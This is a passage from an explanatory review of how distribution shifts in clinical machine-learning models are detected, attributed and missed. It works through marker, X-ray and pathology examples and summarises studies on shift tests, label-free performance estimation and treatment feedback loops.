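The method summarizes each image in two ways, using the diagnostic model's output and a representation from a separate, self-supervised network. This network learns without labels, by training to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different ones to copies of different images. The separate network is used because the diagnostic model's internal representation mostly retains what matters for the diagnosis and may leave out signs of a new scanner.

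The method has five steps:

1. Compare the outputs for reference and incoming images with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, and the representations with an MMD test. Apply a Bonferroni correction, and stop if no result is significant.
2. Estimate the prevalence in the incoming images from the model's outputs, on the assumption of a prior shift.
3. Resample the labelled reference images to match this prevalence.
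4. Compare the representations again. If they no longer differ significantly, the shift is a prior shift.
5. If they still differ, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, a prior shift is present as well. Otherwise, it is a covariate shift alone.

Step 2 uses probabilities rather than flags. For each class i, it looks for a weight wᵢ, the factor by which that class has become more common, such that

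average of pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(x) = share of class i in the reference data,

where pᵢ(x) is the model's probability of class i for image x and the average runs over the incoming images. In the flagged-patient example, this also gives a weight of 2 for the disease and a prevalence of 20%.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, graded breast density in mammograms from the US collection EMBED, and detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs from three collections in the US, India and France. They simulated five kinds of shift by resampling the images. They changed the prevalence, the share of women or the mix of imaging equipment, and they combined a change in prevalence with each of the other two. In PadChest, for example, they raised the prevalence of pneumonia from 4% to 20%, or cut the share of women from 51% to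 25%. They ran each scenario on 200 random samples.

The two summaries detected different shifts. With 1,000 incoming PadChest images, the test of representations detected every change in sex or scanner but only 65% of the changes in prevalence. The test of outputs detected changes in prevalence better, but averaged only 60% across the three types of shift. Together, the two tests detected nearly all the shifts. A self-supervised network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, was in some cases at least as useful as one trained on medical images, so a hospital might not need to train its own network.

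With 500 incoming images, or 250 mammogram exams of four images each, the method correctly identified 91% of prior shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but the simulations favour it. Resampling by label keeps P(X|Y) fixed, which the method requires, and the simulations changed the proportions of existing scanners, which is easier to handle than a new scanner.

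Many of the simulated covariate shifts also had little effect on the model's outputs, which makes them easy to tell from a change in prevalence. In the preprint, the test of outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in sex in chest X-rays, and only a quarter of the equipment changes in samples of 250 mammogram exams. The effect of the scanner in the flagged-patient example would be harder to tell from a change in prevalence. Step 2 would estimate a prevalence of 20%, the outputs would match after resampling, and the images would still differ. If the detailed scores matched too, the method would report a mixed shift even though prevalence had not changed.

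Another weakness of step 4 is that it treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign of no covariate shift. For example, a reference set of 2,000 PadChest images contains about 80 with pneumonia. Raising their share to 20% by discarding healthy images leaves only 400 images, so the test is more likely to miss a subtle covariate shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patients, since it classifies both as covariate shift. They suggest adding recorded information such as age, sex and scanner type. The method also has no category for concept shift, so it would either miss a change in the definition of pneumonia or misclassify it.

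### Causal diagrams

Knowing how people collected and labelled the images can narrow down the possible types of shift before any test. Castro and colleagues first ask whether digitally editing an image would have changed its label. A biopsy result would stay the same after such an edit, so the disease causes the image, and the model predicts a cause from its effect. If the label is a radiologist's outline of a brain tumour, the edit would change it, so the image causes the label.

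The next step is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and add a variable, D, that stands for the dataset. An arrow from D points to whatever differs between the two datasets. This gives five types of shift, with Z again standing for the patient's true anatomy.

| Shift | Direction | What changes | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Image causes label | P(Z) | Older patients | Often none; reweight the training data if the model is too simple |
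| Annotation | Image causes label | P(Y\|X) | A different grading policy | Relabel some images |
| Prevalence | Label causes image | P(Y) | More patients with the disease | Reweight by the new prevalence |
| Manifestation | Label causes image | P(Z\|Y) | The disease affects the anatomy differently | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X\|Z) | A new scanner | Align the images and standardise their brightness |

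In the flagged-patient example, a prior shift has an arrow from D to the disease, while a scanner change has one from D to the image. The diagram can't determine which arrow is right, but it shows what to check, such as local disease statistics for a prior shift and equipment records for a scanner change. Similarly, Butler and colleagues note that covariate shift can arise from several causal diagrams, even in a simple setting.

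Radiologists grade breast density by looking at the mammogram, so by the editing test the image causes the label. In Castro and colleagues' scheme, a change in the frequency of density grades would then come from different patients or different grading, either of which might also change P(X|Y). The simulated prior shifts in density kept P(X|Y) fixed, so they may be easier to identify than real shifts in density.

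The causal direction between image and label is sometimes unclear. A label taken from a radiology report, such as a pneumonia label in PadChest, looks like an effect of the image, but the radiologist may also have used blood tests.

The way researchers choose patients can also create a mismatch. Doctors usually biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions doesn't represent all lesions. Castro and colleagues recommend recording this selection in the diagram, along with differences in the patients, labels and equipment.

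### Tracing a shift to individual variables

Health records have named variables, so an analyst can look for the ones responsible for a shift. If labels are available, the analyst can first divide a drop in performance between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X).

Suppose a model in the earlier marker example predicts death for every patient with a positive marker. It is wrong for 60% of positive patients and 5% of negative ones, or 21.5% of all patients. Positive patients then rise from 30% to 50% of the hospital's admissions, and the hospital adopts the treatment that halves their mortality to 20%. The model's error rate rises to 42.5%.

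If the mix of patients changes first, the error rate rises by 11 percentage points, and the treatment then adds 10. In the opposite order, the treatment adds 6 points and the mix adds 15. The total is 21 points either way, but each shift's share depends on the order. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a shift's average contribution over the possible orders, which here is 13 points for the mix and 8 for the treatment. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in performance among any number of shifts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead compares the two datasets on kinds of patient that occur in both, since P(Y|X) can't be compared for patients found in only one.

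*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extends this to single variables. One model in the study used four demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% in general patients but 53% in those with heart failure, and most of the drop came from differences in the inputs.

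Testing each variable separately helped little because nearly all of them had shifted. The researchers instead estimated how much of the variation in performance loss a shift in each variable could explain. The estimates were highest for two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. It remained uncertain which of the two diagnoses ranked higher.

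If a diagnosis appears more often in the records because the patients differ, retraining the model may help, but if staff only record it differently, it may be better for the hospital to change its documentation.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, describe a case where the search found a correctable fault. They moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the patients.

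Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) has reduced performance by more than a set tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup. It then tests whether a shift in one or a few variables could explain the loss. The number of emergency visits was the leading candidate for both kinds of change, which can mean that the variable's definition has changed, as with the more sensitive assay earlier. The researchers checked the data and found that the two hospitals extracted the variable differently. After they corrected this, the loss from the change in inputs was no longer significant.

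Singh and colleagues still had to inspect the extraction procedure to establish the cause. SHIFT also keeps a variable as a possible explanation when a test fails to rule it out, so a small dataset may leave many candidates. In simulations with 8,000 records from each source, SHIFT detected 94% of covariate shifts confined to a subgroup, but only 56% of such changes in P(Y|X).

### When the outcome and a few inputs shift together

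These methods need labels from the new setting. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) try to avoid this requirement by assuming a sparse joint shift, where the outcome and a few inputs may change together, but the distribution of the other inputs, given those inputs and the outcome, stays the same.

They illustrate it with a model that predicts positive COVID-19 tests. In the original data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the simulated new data, the share rose to 50% among younger people and 80% among older people, as might happen with a variant that affects older people more. People who test positive are now older on average, which rules out an ordinary prior shift. The risk at a given age has also changed, which rules out a covariate shift.

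If the symptoms of infected and uninfected people in each age group stay the same, the new mix of symptoms shows how many in that group are infected. This is the same reasoning as for flagged patients, applied to each age group separately. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, doesn't require specifying in advance that age is the input involved. It searches for the small set of inputs, and the weights for them and the outcome, that best reproduce the new data. Here the correct weight is 2 for older people who test positive (80%/40%) and 1.25 for younger ones (50%/40%). Applying the weights to the old labelled records gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data.

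SEES correctly identified age and estimated that accuracy had fallen by 16.7 percentage points, while the true fall was 15.5. A method that assumed a prior shift estimated a fall of 26.3 points, and one that assumed a covariate shift estimated a fall of 1.6.

The sparsity assumption is essential because, if too many inputs can change with the outcome, different combinations of changes can produce the same unlabelled data. The remaining inputs must also differ enough between people with and without the outcome. In the experiments, the error usually grew as more inputs shifted, and SEES did slightly worse than the specialised method when only the prevalence changed. It did better on average across real shifts between US states and years, but those data concerned employment, income and insurance, not clinical care. Replacing a hospital's record system could change dozens of variables at once,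 and such a shift would not be sparse.

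## Which shifts cannot be detected from the recorded data?

SEES can estimate performance without labels only because it assumes that few inputs have shifted. Without such an assumption, some shifts cannot be detected from the available records. Some of these could not be detected from any number of similar records, while others are missed only because the records are too few or lack a necessary detail.

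### When the inputs stay the same

The new treatment in the marker example lowers the risk for positive patients from 40% to 20%, but it doesn't change the marker results or, therefore, the model's predictions. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, the MMD and classifiers of old and new records all use either the inputs X or numbers calculated from them, such as the model's predictions. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from X, so these tests would raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed, even with a million patients.

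Solozobov (2026) confirmed this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US lender. One experiment changed the relation between borrowers' data and repayment without changing the data. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence, and none of them changed in any period. This result was almost inevitable because no monitor used the outcomes, so the experiment is a check on the reasoning and not evidence of how often such shifts occur.

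Outcomes would reveal the new treatment quickly. If the old risk was exactly 40%, a test at the 5% level would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% from the outcomes of about 40 positive patients. The doctors' knowledge of the treatment and the pharmacy's record of the drug would be enough to list an expected shift even sooner, but not to measure its effect.

### Two error rates from the same data

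Even when the inputs do change, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it is not possible in general to work out from them what has happened to the model's accuracy. In the marker example, suppose the share of patients who test positive rises from 30% to 50% and no outcomes have arrived yet. Both columns of the table fit the old records and the new marker results perfectly.

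| Per 1,000 new patients | If covariate shift | If prior shift |
|---|---|---|
| Positive patients | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths | 225 | 511 |
| Risk for a positive patient | 40% | 79% |
| Risk for a negative patient | 5% | 23% |
| Errors, if the model predicts death for every positive patient | 32.5% | 22% |

Both columns start from the same data, so a method that gives the right error rate for one must give the wrong rate for the other. The flagged-patient example had the same problem. Garg and colleagues show that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new patients only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions together leave a single possible P(Y|X) for those patients. Anyone who knew that P(Y|X) could also build the best possible model for them, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

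Either assumption is enough to get an answer. Under covariate shift, the analyst weights the old patients by how much more or less common their marker result has become, which is 500/300 for positive patients and 500/700 for negative ones. This requires every kind of new patient to occur in the old data. A hospital that had never treated children, for example, couldn't estimate their risk this way. Under prior shift, the analyst weights the old patients by outcome instead, using 511/155 for those who died and 489/845 for survivors.

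The inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. A prior shift alone can only produce a share of positive tests between 21% (the share among survivors) and 77% (the share among those who died), so if 90% of new patients tested positive, something else must have changed. But a share of 50% doesn't confirm a prior shift, and without any assumption the number of deaths could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Labels would distinguish prior shift from covariate shift, because among 50 positive patients, about 40 would die under prior shift and about 20 under covariate shift.

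Garg and colleagues also propose a way to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence, and they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

### Prediction sets without labels

A model might avoid some errors by listing every plausible diagnosis (a prediction set) instead of choosing one. A hospital might require the list to include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients with each disease, because a 90% average over all patients could hide repeated failures on a rare disease.

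*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the shift is unrestricted, any label-free rule that meets this requirement must sometimes add useless entries to its prediction sets. For example, two eye clinics might receive the same mixture of clear and blurred photographs. At the first, every patient with severe disease has a clear photograph. At the second, many have blurred ones, which the model gives a low score for severe disease. To meet the requirement at the second clinic, the model has to list severe disease for many blurred photographs. Without labels, it has to do the same at the first clinic, where those entries are useless. More unlabelled photographs wouldn't help, because the clinics differ only in which photographs come from patients with severe disease.

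They also calculated how many labels would solve the problem. For five diagnoses, a 90% requirement and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 51 labelled patients with each diagnosis. With fewer, it has to list that diagnosis for everyone. If one patient in 100 has the rarest diagnosis, finding 51 such patients means labelling about 5,100. Halving the error in the threshold for including a diagnosis takes roughly four times as many labels.

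The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out label-free guarantees under covariate or prior shift. The experiments used action recognition and general image data, so they don't indicate how often such failures occur in clinics.

### A shift that a monitor misses despite having the labels

Some monitors can miss a large shift even when every outcome is available. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) studied betting methods like the one behind WATCH, which rank each new case by how unusual its outcome is given its inputs.

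Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from age and adds half a unit for each extra year. The hospital's patients become 20 years older on average, and their average blood pressure rises by 10 units. The predictions rise by 10 units too, so the errors have the same distribution as before and the monitor has nothing to bet on. For two normally distributed variables whose spread and correlation stay the same, this happens whenever

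change in mean of Y = ρ × (σ_Y/σ_X) × change in mean of X,

where ρ is the correlation and σ the standard deviation. The factor before the change in X is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X, so the average patient simply moves along that line.

Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 cases before a change and 10,000 after it, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. When both means rose by 2, the gambler's winnings exceeded 10²⁵⁵ times the original stake. When the mean of X rose by 20 and the mean of Y by 10, the gambler won nothing, even though the old and new cases no longer overlapped on a graph.

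This is a covariate shift, and the predictions were as accurate after it as before. A monitor of prediction errors arguably should not flag it, and a simple check of the inputs would have detected it immediately. More worryingly, someone who knows how a monitor works could design a shift to escape it. It is also unknown whether scores from neural networks and other flexible models have similar blind spots. A second score for how far each case lies from the old average solves the problem in the simulation, but the two scores together might miss some other change. Running several separate monitors covers more kinds of shift, but requires a Bonferroni or similar correction.

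### Small samples and small groups

In practice, a shift can go undetected because the hospital has too few patients. If the new treatment had reduced the risk for positive patients only from 40% to 36%, detecting the change with the same power would take about 1,160 positive patients instead of 40. Reaching that number would take nearly 3,900 admissions, and a small hospital might change its treatment again before then. Several hospitals that introduced the same treatment could pool their results.

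Changes in a small group of patients are harder to detect because the other patients dilute them in the overall results. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of patients, and its accuracy falls to 60% in a group that makes up 2% of patients. Overall accuracy falls to 89.4%, and detecting that change would take about 20,000 labelled patients. Fewer than 20 labelled patients from the group would be enough, but someone has to know which group to check.

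Recorded characteristics may not identify the patients for whom a model performs poorly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity and other findings. The researchers then grouped similar images automatically, using the model's predictions along with representations from a separate, non-medical network for images and text. Accuracy in the resulting 15 groups ranged from 61% to 92%. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst groups, where accuracy was 76%.

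The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic groups, because the model's predictions helped to form them. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in nearly everyone, so its specificity was inevitably poor. Accuracy also varied partly because the condition was more common in some groups than in others. Still, two groups with similar recorded characteristics had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, which suggests that they differed in some unrecorded way. If a hospital began to receive more patients like those in the group with 15% sensitivity, the model would miss more enlarged hearts, but the mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups might stay the same.

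Looking for unusual images would not solve this because, as Koch and colleagues point out, every image after such a shift resembles some of the original images, and only the proportions have changed. Automatic grouping can suggest where to look, but the researchers still needed labels to measure accuracy in each group. Many manufacturers don't report even basic groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age.

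### Missing details

An unrecorded variable can make a simple shift impossible to identify from the recorded data. Suppose half of the positive patients smoke, and that their risk of death is 60%, compared with 20% for non-smokers. The average risk is the same 40% as before. If the share of smokers falls to a quarter, the average risk falls to 30%. If smoking were recorded, this would be an ordinary covariate shift that any test of the inputs could detect. Without that record, the marker results are unchanged but P(Y|X) is different. The hospital could see the lower mortality in the outcomes, but it would need a patient survey or another source of data on smoking to find the reason.

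Measurement errors can also depend on unrecorded variables. Alderman and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. If a hospital doesn't record skin colour, a change in its patients could make the oxygen readings less accurate, and nothing in the data would explain why. Comparing some of the readings with laboratory measurements from blood samples would reveal the errors.

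Analysts also discard details that the hospital did record. The three components in the MIMIC-IV study, for example, kept only 15% of the variation between patients. When Koch and colleagues shrank retinal photographs from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96, their classifier's detection rate for a shift to low-quality images fell from 81% to 45% with 100 test images. Analysts can easily recover the lost detail if the original files still exist.

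De-identification can blur the date of a change. Suppose the new treatment arrived at the start of 2015, and the curators' estimate of each admission's year is equally likely to be correct, one year early or one year late. The risk for positive patients then appears to be 40% in 2013, 33% in 2014, 27% in 2015 and 20% in 2016. The sudden change looks gradual and seems to begin before the treatment arrived. The curators, who have the real dates, could run the analysis themselves and publish only the results. Recommendation 1.3b of the STANDING Together consensus asks curators to document any such modification and the reason for it.

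Finally, a change may have happened before the data begin. A dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess that began in 2009 would contain no sign of the hospital's switch to a new record system in 2008. A model trained on it might perform steadily for years, then fail at a hospital that still used the old system. Older records, equipment inventories and long-serving staff are the obvious sources of information about such changes.

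### When treatment changes the outcome

Once doctors act on a model's warnings, even complete and accurate outcome data can be misleading. Suppose that doctors in the marker example gave positive patients the new treatment because the model had flagged them. Mortality among these patients would fall to 20%, and the marker results and deaths would be the same as if the hospital had introduced the treatment independently of the model. The recorded positive predictive value would again be 20%, even though the model would still correctly predict what would happen without treatment. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, it would predict a risk of only 20%, and doctors might stop giving the treatment that had lowered the risk.

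Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose real performance never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low and the recorded positive predictive value about 65% too low, in relative terms. They propose a correction,

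corrected PPV = recorded PPV − CE / P(alert),

where PPV is the positive predictive value and CE is the change in the overall frequency of the outcome that the model caused. Here the warnings prevented 60 deaths per 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.06. With alerts for 30% of patients, the corrected value is 0.2 + 0.06/0.3 = 0.4, as it should be.

CE is hard to determine because nobody observes which patients would have died without treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment and the number of extra patients who received it. Unless the effect comes from a randomised trial, the estimate assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No analysis of the same records can test that assumption.

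A simpler idea is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that calibration can be monitored this way under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded factors, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The second is that any bias from doctors using unrecorded information stays constant. For example, if doctors always treat the sickest patients, those left untreated at a predicted risk of 40% might have a real risk of 30%. A later rise to 35% would still be detectable, because the ten-point bias would be the same in both periods.

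Neither condition helps if doctors treat everyone at high risk, because that leaves no untreated high-risk patients to monitor. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, detection took much longer if the shift mainly affected high-risk patients. When the shift affected low-risk patients just as strongly, how much doctors trusted the model made little difference. In the worst simulation of changing habits, doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information when the risk changed, and the monitor's power fell by 30%.

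A hospital could instead randomise some decisions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated this for a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where doctors can arrange a follow-up appointment or provide ordinary care. Randomisation sped up detection if the shift affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it if the shift affected those with ordinary care, because it left fewer patients with ordinary care. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when risk changed for everyone, but among the slowest in some other situations. It was fastest in the first case partly because the model's introduction had already lowered the recorded positive predictive value.

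The two approaches differ on negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome. Feng and colleagues expect treatment to make this value look too high, because they judge each treatment option separately and the patients who receive ordinary care tend to be at lower risk. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment doesn't change the value if the model affects care only through its alerts, since unflagged patients then receive the same care as before. Which result applies depends on how doctors use the model and what the hospital wants to measure.

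A model's measured performance can also improve when treatment decisions based on it harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with a good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, although they are the ones who benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of an equal number with fast-growing ones used to survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the second group falls to 20%. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. A calibration check would detect the fall in survival, but analysts could easily attribute it to a deadlier disease. Treatment records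 would show who had lost radiotherapy, and a randomised comparison would show the harm.

A model may determine which outcomes the hospital records. Suppose only flagged patients have a biopsy, and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. Of every 100 patients with cancer, the hospital now finds 60 instead of 80, so the disease falsely appears to have become rarer. To find the missed cases, doctors have to examine a random sample of unflagged patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that, when AI judges check the output of other clinical AI systems, clinicians review random and high-risk samples of both the outputs the judges accept and those they reject. Clinicians also need new cases, because repeatedly scoring the same reference cases can't show whether a judge is reliable for current patients.

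### Does "undetectable" just mean "not yet labelled"?

Labels would reveal most of the shifts that are hidden because the inputs don't change, or because several explanations fit them. A few dozen labels that arrived promptly would distinguish the two columns of the earlier table. But labels can take too long. A model that predicts heart attacks over ten years could be out of date long before its first complete set of outcomes is available. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives such long-range predictions as a reason why labels may be unavailable, and tracks disagreement between models instead. This method also depends on the inputs, so it can't detect a pure concept shift.

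The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 20 of 100 positive patients die within 30 days, 15 of them in the first week. After a week, those 15 deaths are the only final outcomes, so mortality calculated from them would be 100%. The hospital should compare first-week deaths with those among earlier patients, or wait until 30 days have passed for all 100.

Labeling more data doesn't recover a blurred date or records from before a change. It also can't reveal what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, because that outcome never occurs. The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random selection of patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding the output may put those patients at risk once the model is part of standard care.

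## Does a detected shift mean that the algorithm performs worse?

A detected shift does not necessarily mean that the algorithm performs worse. Tests for a shift compare two sets of records, but performance also depends on how the algorithm uses those records. A shift is harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance, and it can worsen one measure while leaving another unchanged. In the marker example, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75 when the share of positive patients rose from 30% to 50%, but the model still predicted the right number of deaths.

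Several research teams have looked for shifts in past data that already had labels, so they could check whether performance changed too.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients. Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto, took the X-rays between 2016 and 2020. Because of the pandemic, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs became frequent in the X-rays, and people with other diseases came to hospital less often.

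The researchers studied a model that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in medical images. They tracked its average AUROC across the findings and ran an MMD test on the images' representations and the model's outputs together. Each test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The test detected the start and the end of the first COVID-19 wave, both with some delay, while the AUROC hardly changed.

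Average performance can stay stable during a shift partly because an average over 14 findings can hide changes in some of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%. F1 scores for individual findings, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, were more likely to reveal the shift, but they were also noisy. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. A detected shift is also a poor proxy for worse performance, since a test can detect a real and medically obvious change while average performance is stable.

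The stable AUROC is weaker evidence that the model remained safe. It covers 14 findings from a standard list that predates COVID-19, so it doesn't measure how well the model would have recognised the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote during the pandemic could have affected the labels.

The test's sensitivity also varied between patient groups in ways that had little to do with performance. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a shift when the researchers replaced 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when they used patients over 65. The AUROC was stable in most of these simulations too.

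### Two hospitals with different scanners

A larger shift does not necessarily reduce performance more. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that looks for tumours in microscope images of tissue. The model learned from 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. It compares each image with two sentences, one describing a tumour and one describing normal tissue, and chooses the closer match.

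The images came from five hospitals. Three used the same type of scanner and supplied the reference data, while the other two each used a different type. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals. They measured how much these batches differed from the reference data and compared the results with those for ordinary batches from the reference hospitals.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
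|---|---|---|
| Shift by MMD, relative to ordinary variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, relative to ordinary variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each part of the representation usually varies. By this measure, hospital 5 had the larger shift, yet the model performed slightly better there. Guan and Zhou call input shift "unsigned" because it measures the size of a change but not whether the change helps or harms the model.

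The confidence index is twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 50%. It is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is either 0% or 100%. The index moved in the same direction as the AUROC at both hospitals, falling at one and rising at the other.

Two hospitals are too few to establish that this usually happens, and the 20 batches from each add little evidence because they are repeated samples of the same shift. The size of the change in confidence also didn't match the size of the change in AUROC. Confidence changed about twice as much at hospital 5, where the AUROC barely changed, as at hospital 4, where the AUROC fell sharply. The index would also miss a model that became confidently wrong.

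### How a classifier can ignore a change

A neural network usually classifies an image in two stages. It first turns the image into a representation, h, and then its last layer calculates a score for each disease as a weighted sum of the numbers in h. With the weights in a table W and a constant b for each disease, the scores are

z = Wh + b.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers and the score is their sum. An image with the representation (2, 3) has a score of 5. If a new scanner changes the representation to (7, −2), the score is still 5. A test on representations would correctly detect the change, but the prediction would be the same. More generally, adding δ to the representation does not change the scores if Wδ = 0.

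In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created shifts that were certain to be harmless by changing how images were represented without changing the classifiers' outputs. They analysed the scores that two public chest X-ray classifiers gave for five diseases. Each classifier represents an X-ray as 1,024 numbers, and this representation can move in 1,019 independent directions without changing any of the five scores. For each classifier, the researchers made three changes of increasing size that also left its outputs for other diseases the same.

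They then ran two monitors based on MMD. One used the representations, compressed to 64 components, and the other used the five scores. The representation monitor raised an alarm for all six harmless changes, and the output monitor raised none. The alarms correctly indicated a shift, but they would have been false if taken as warnings of worse performance.

The researchers also altered real X-rays with ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise, brightness and rotation, each at three strengths. Across both classifiers, the representation monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52% of the time. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by squared distance, was in directions that did not affect the five scores.

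The output monitor was sometimes the more sensitive of the two. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, the researchers made six changes, each of which raised all five scores by the same amount. The output monitor detected the four larger changes, which also worsened the Brier score, while the representation monitor detected none of the six.

### Which signals predicted which kind of harm

Badea and colleagues next tested whether the size of a signal predicts how much performance falls. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of image change in one classifier, then used it to predict the drop in performance from the tenth kind in the other classifier. The table shows the average error of these predictions divided by the error from guessing the average drop every time. A value below 1 means the formula did better than guessing the average.

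| Signal | Brier score | Calibration | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on representations | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The average change in predicted probabilities was the best signal for the Brier score and calibration, but it was worse than guessing for AUROC and F1. This makes sense because AUROC, unlike calibration, depends only on how the probabilities rank patients. MMD on representations had the opposite pattern.

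The planned analysis covered only the Brier score, so the other columns are exploratory. Three signals, all based on the classifiers' outputs, predicted the Brier score significantly better than guessing after a correction for multiple tests.

Both main classifiers also fell short of the average AUROC of 0.75 that the study's protocol required, reaching 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so the researchers kept them and limited their claims to how monitors behave. This doesn't affect the results for harmless changes, which follow from algebra, but the signals might have ranked differently with better classifiers.

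The two classifiers in the follow-up had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. Their representation monitors again detected all six harmless changes, while their output monitors detected none of them. This time, the representation signals predicted changes in the Brier score better than guessing. There is therefore good evidence that detecting a change is different from detecting harm, but the choice of signal for each kind of harm remains tentative. The 30 image changes were also artificial, so they may not resemble the changes that occur when a hospital replaces its equipment.

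### Losses within groups of patients

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for shifts in hospital records rather than images. They simulated deploying a model on past data from 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and blood transfusions, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

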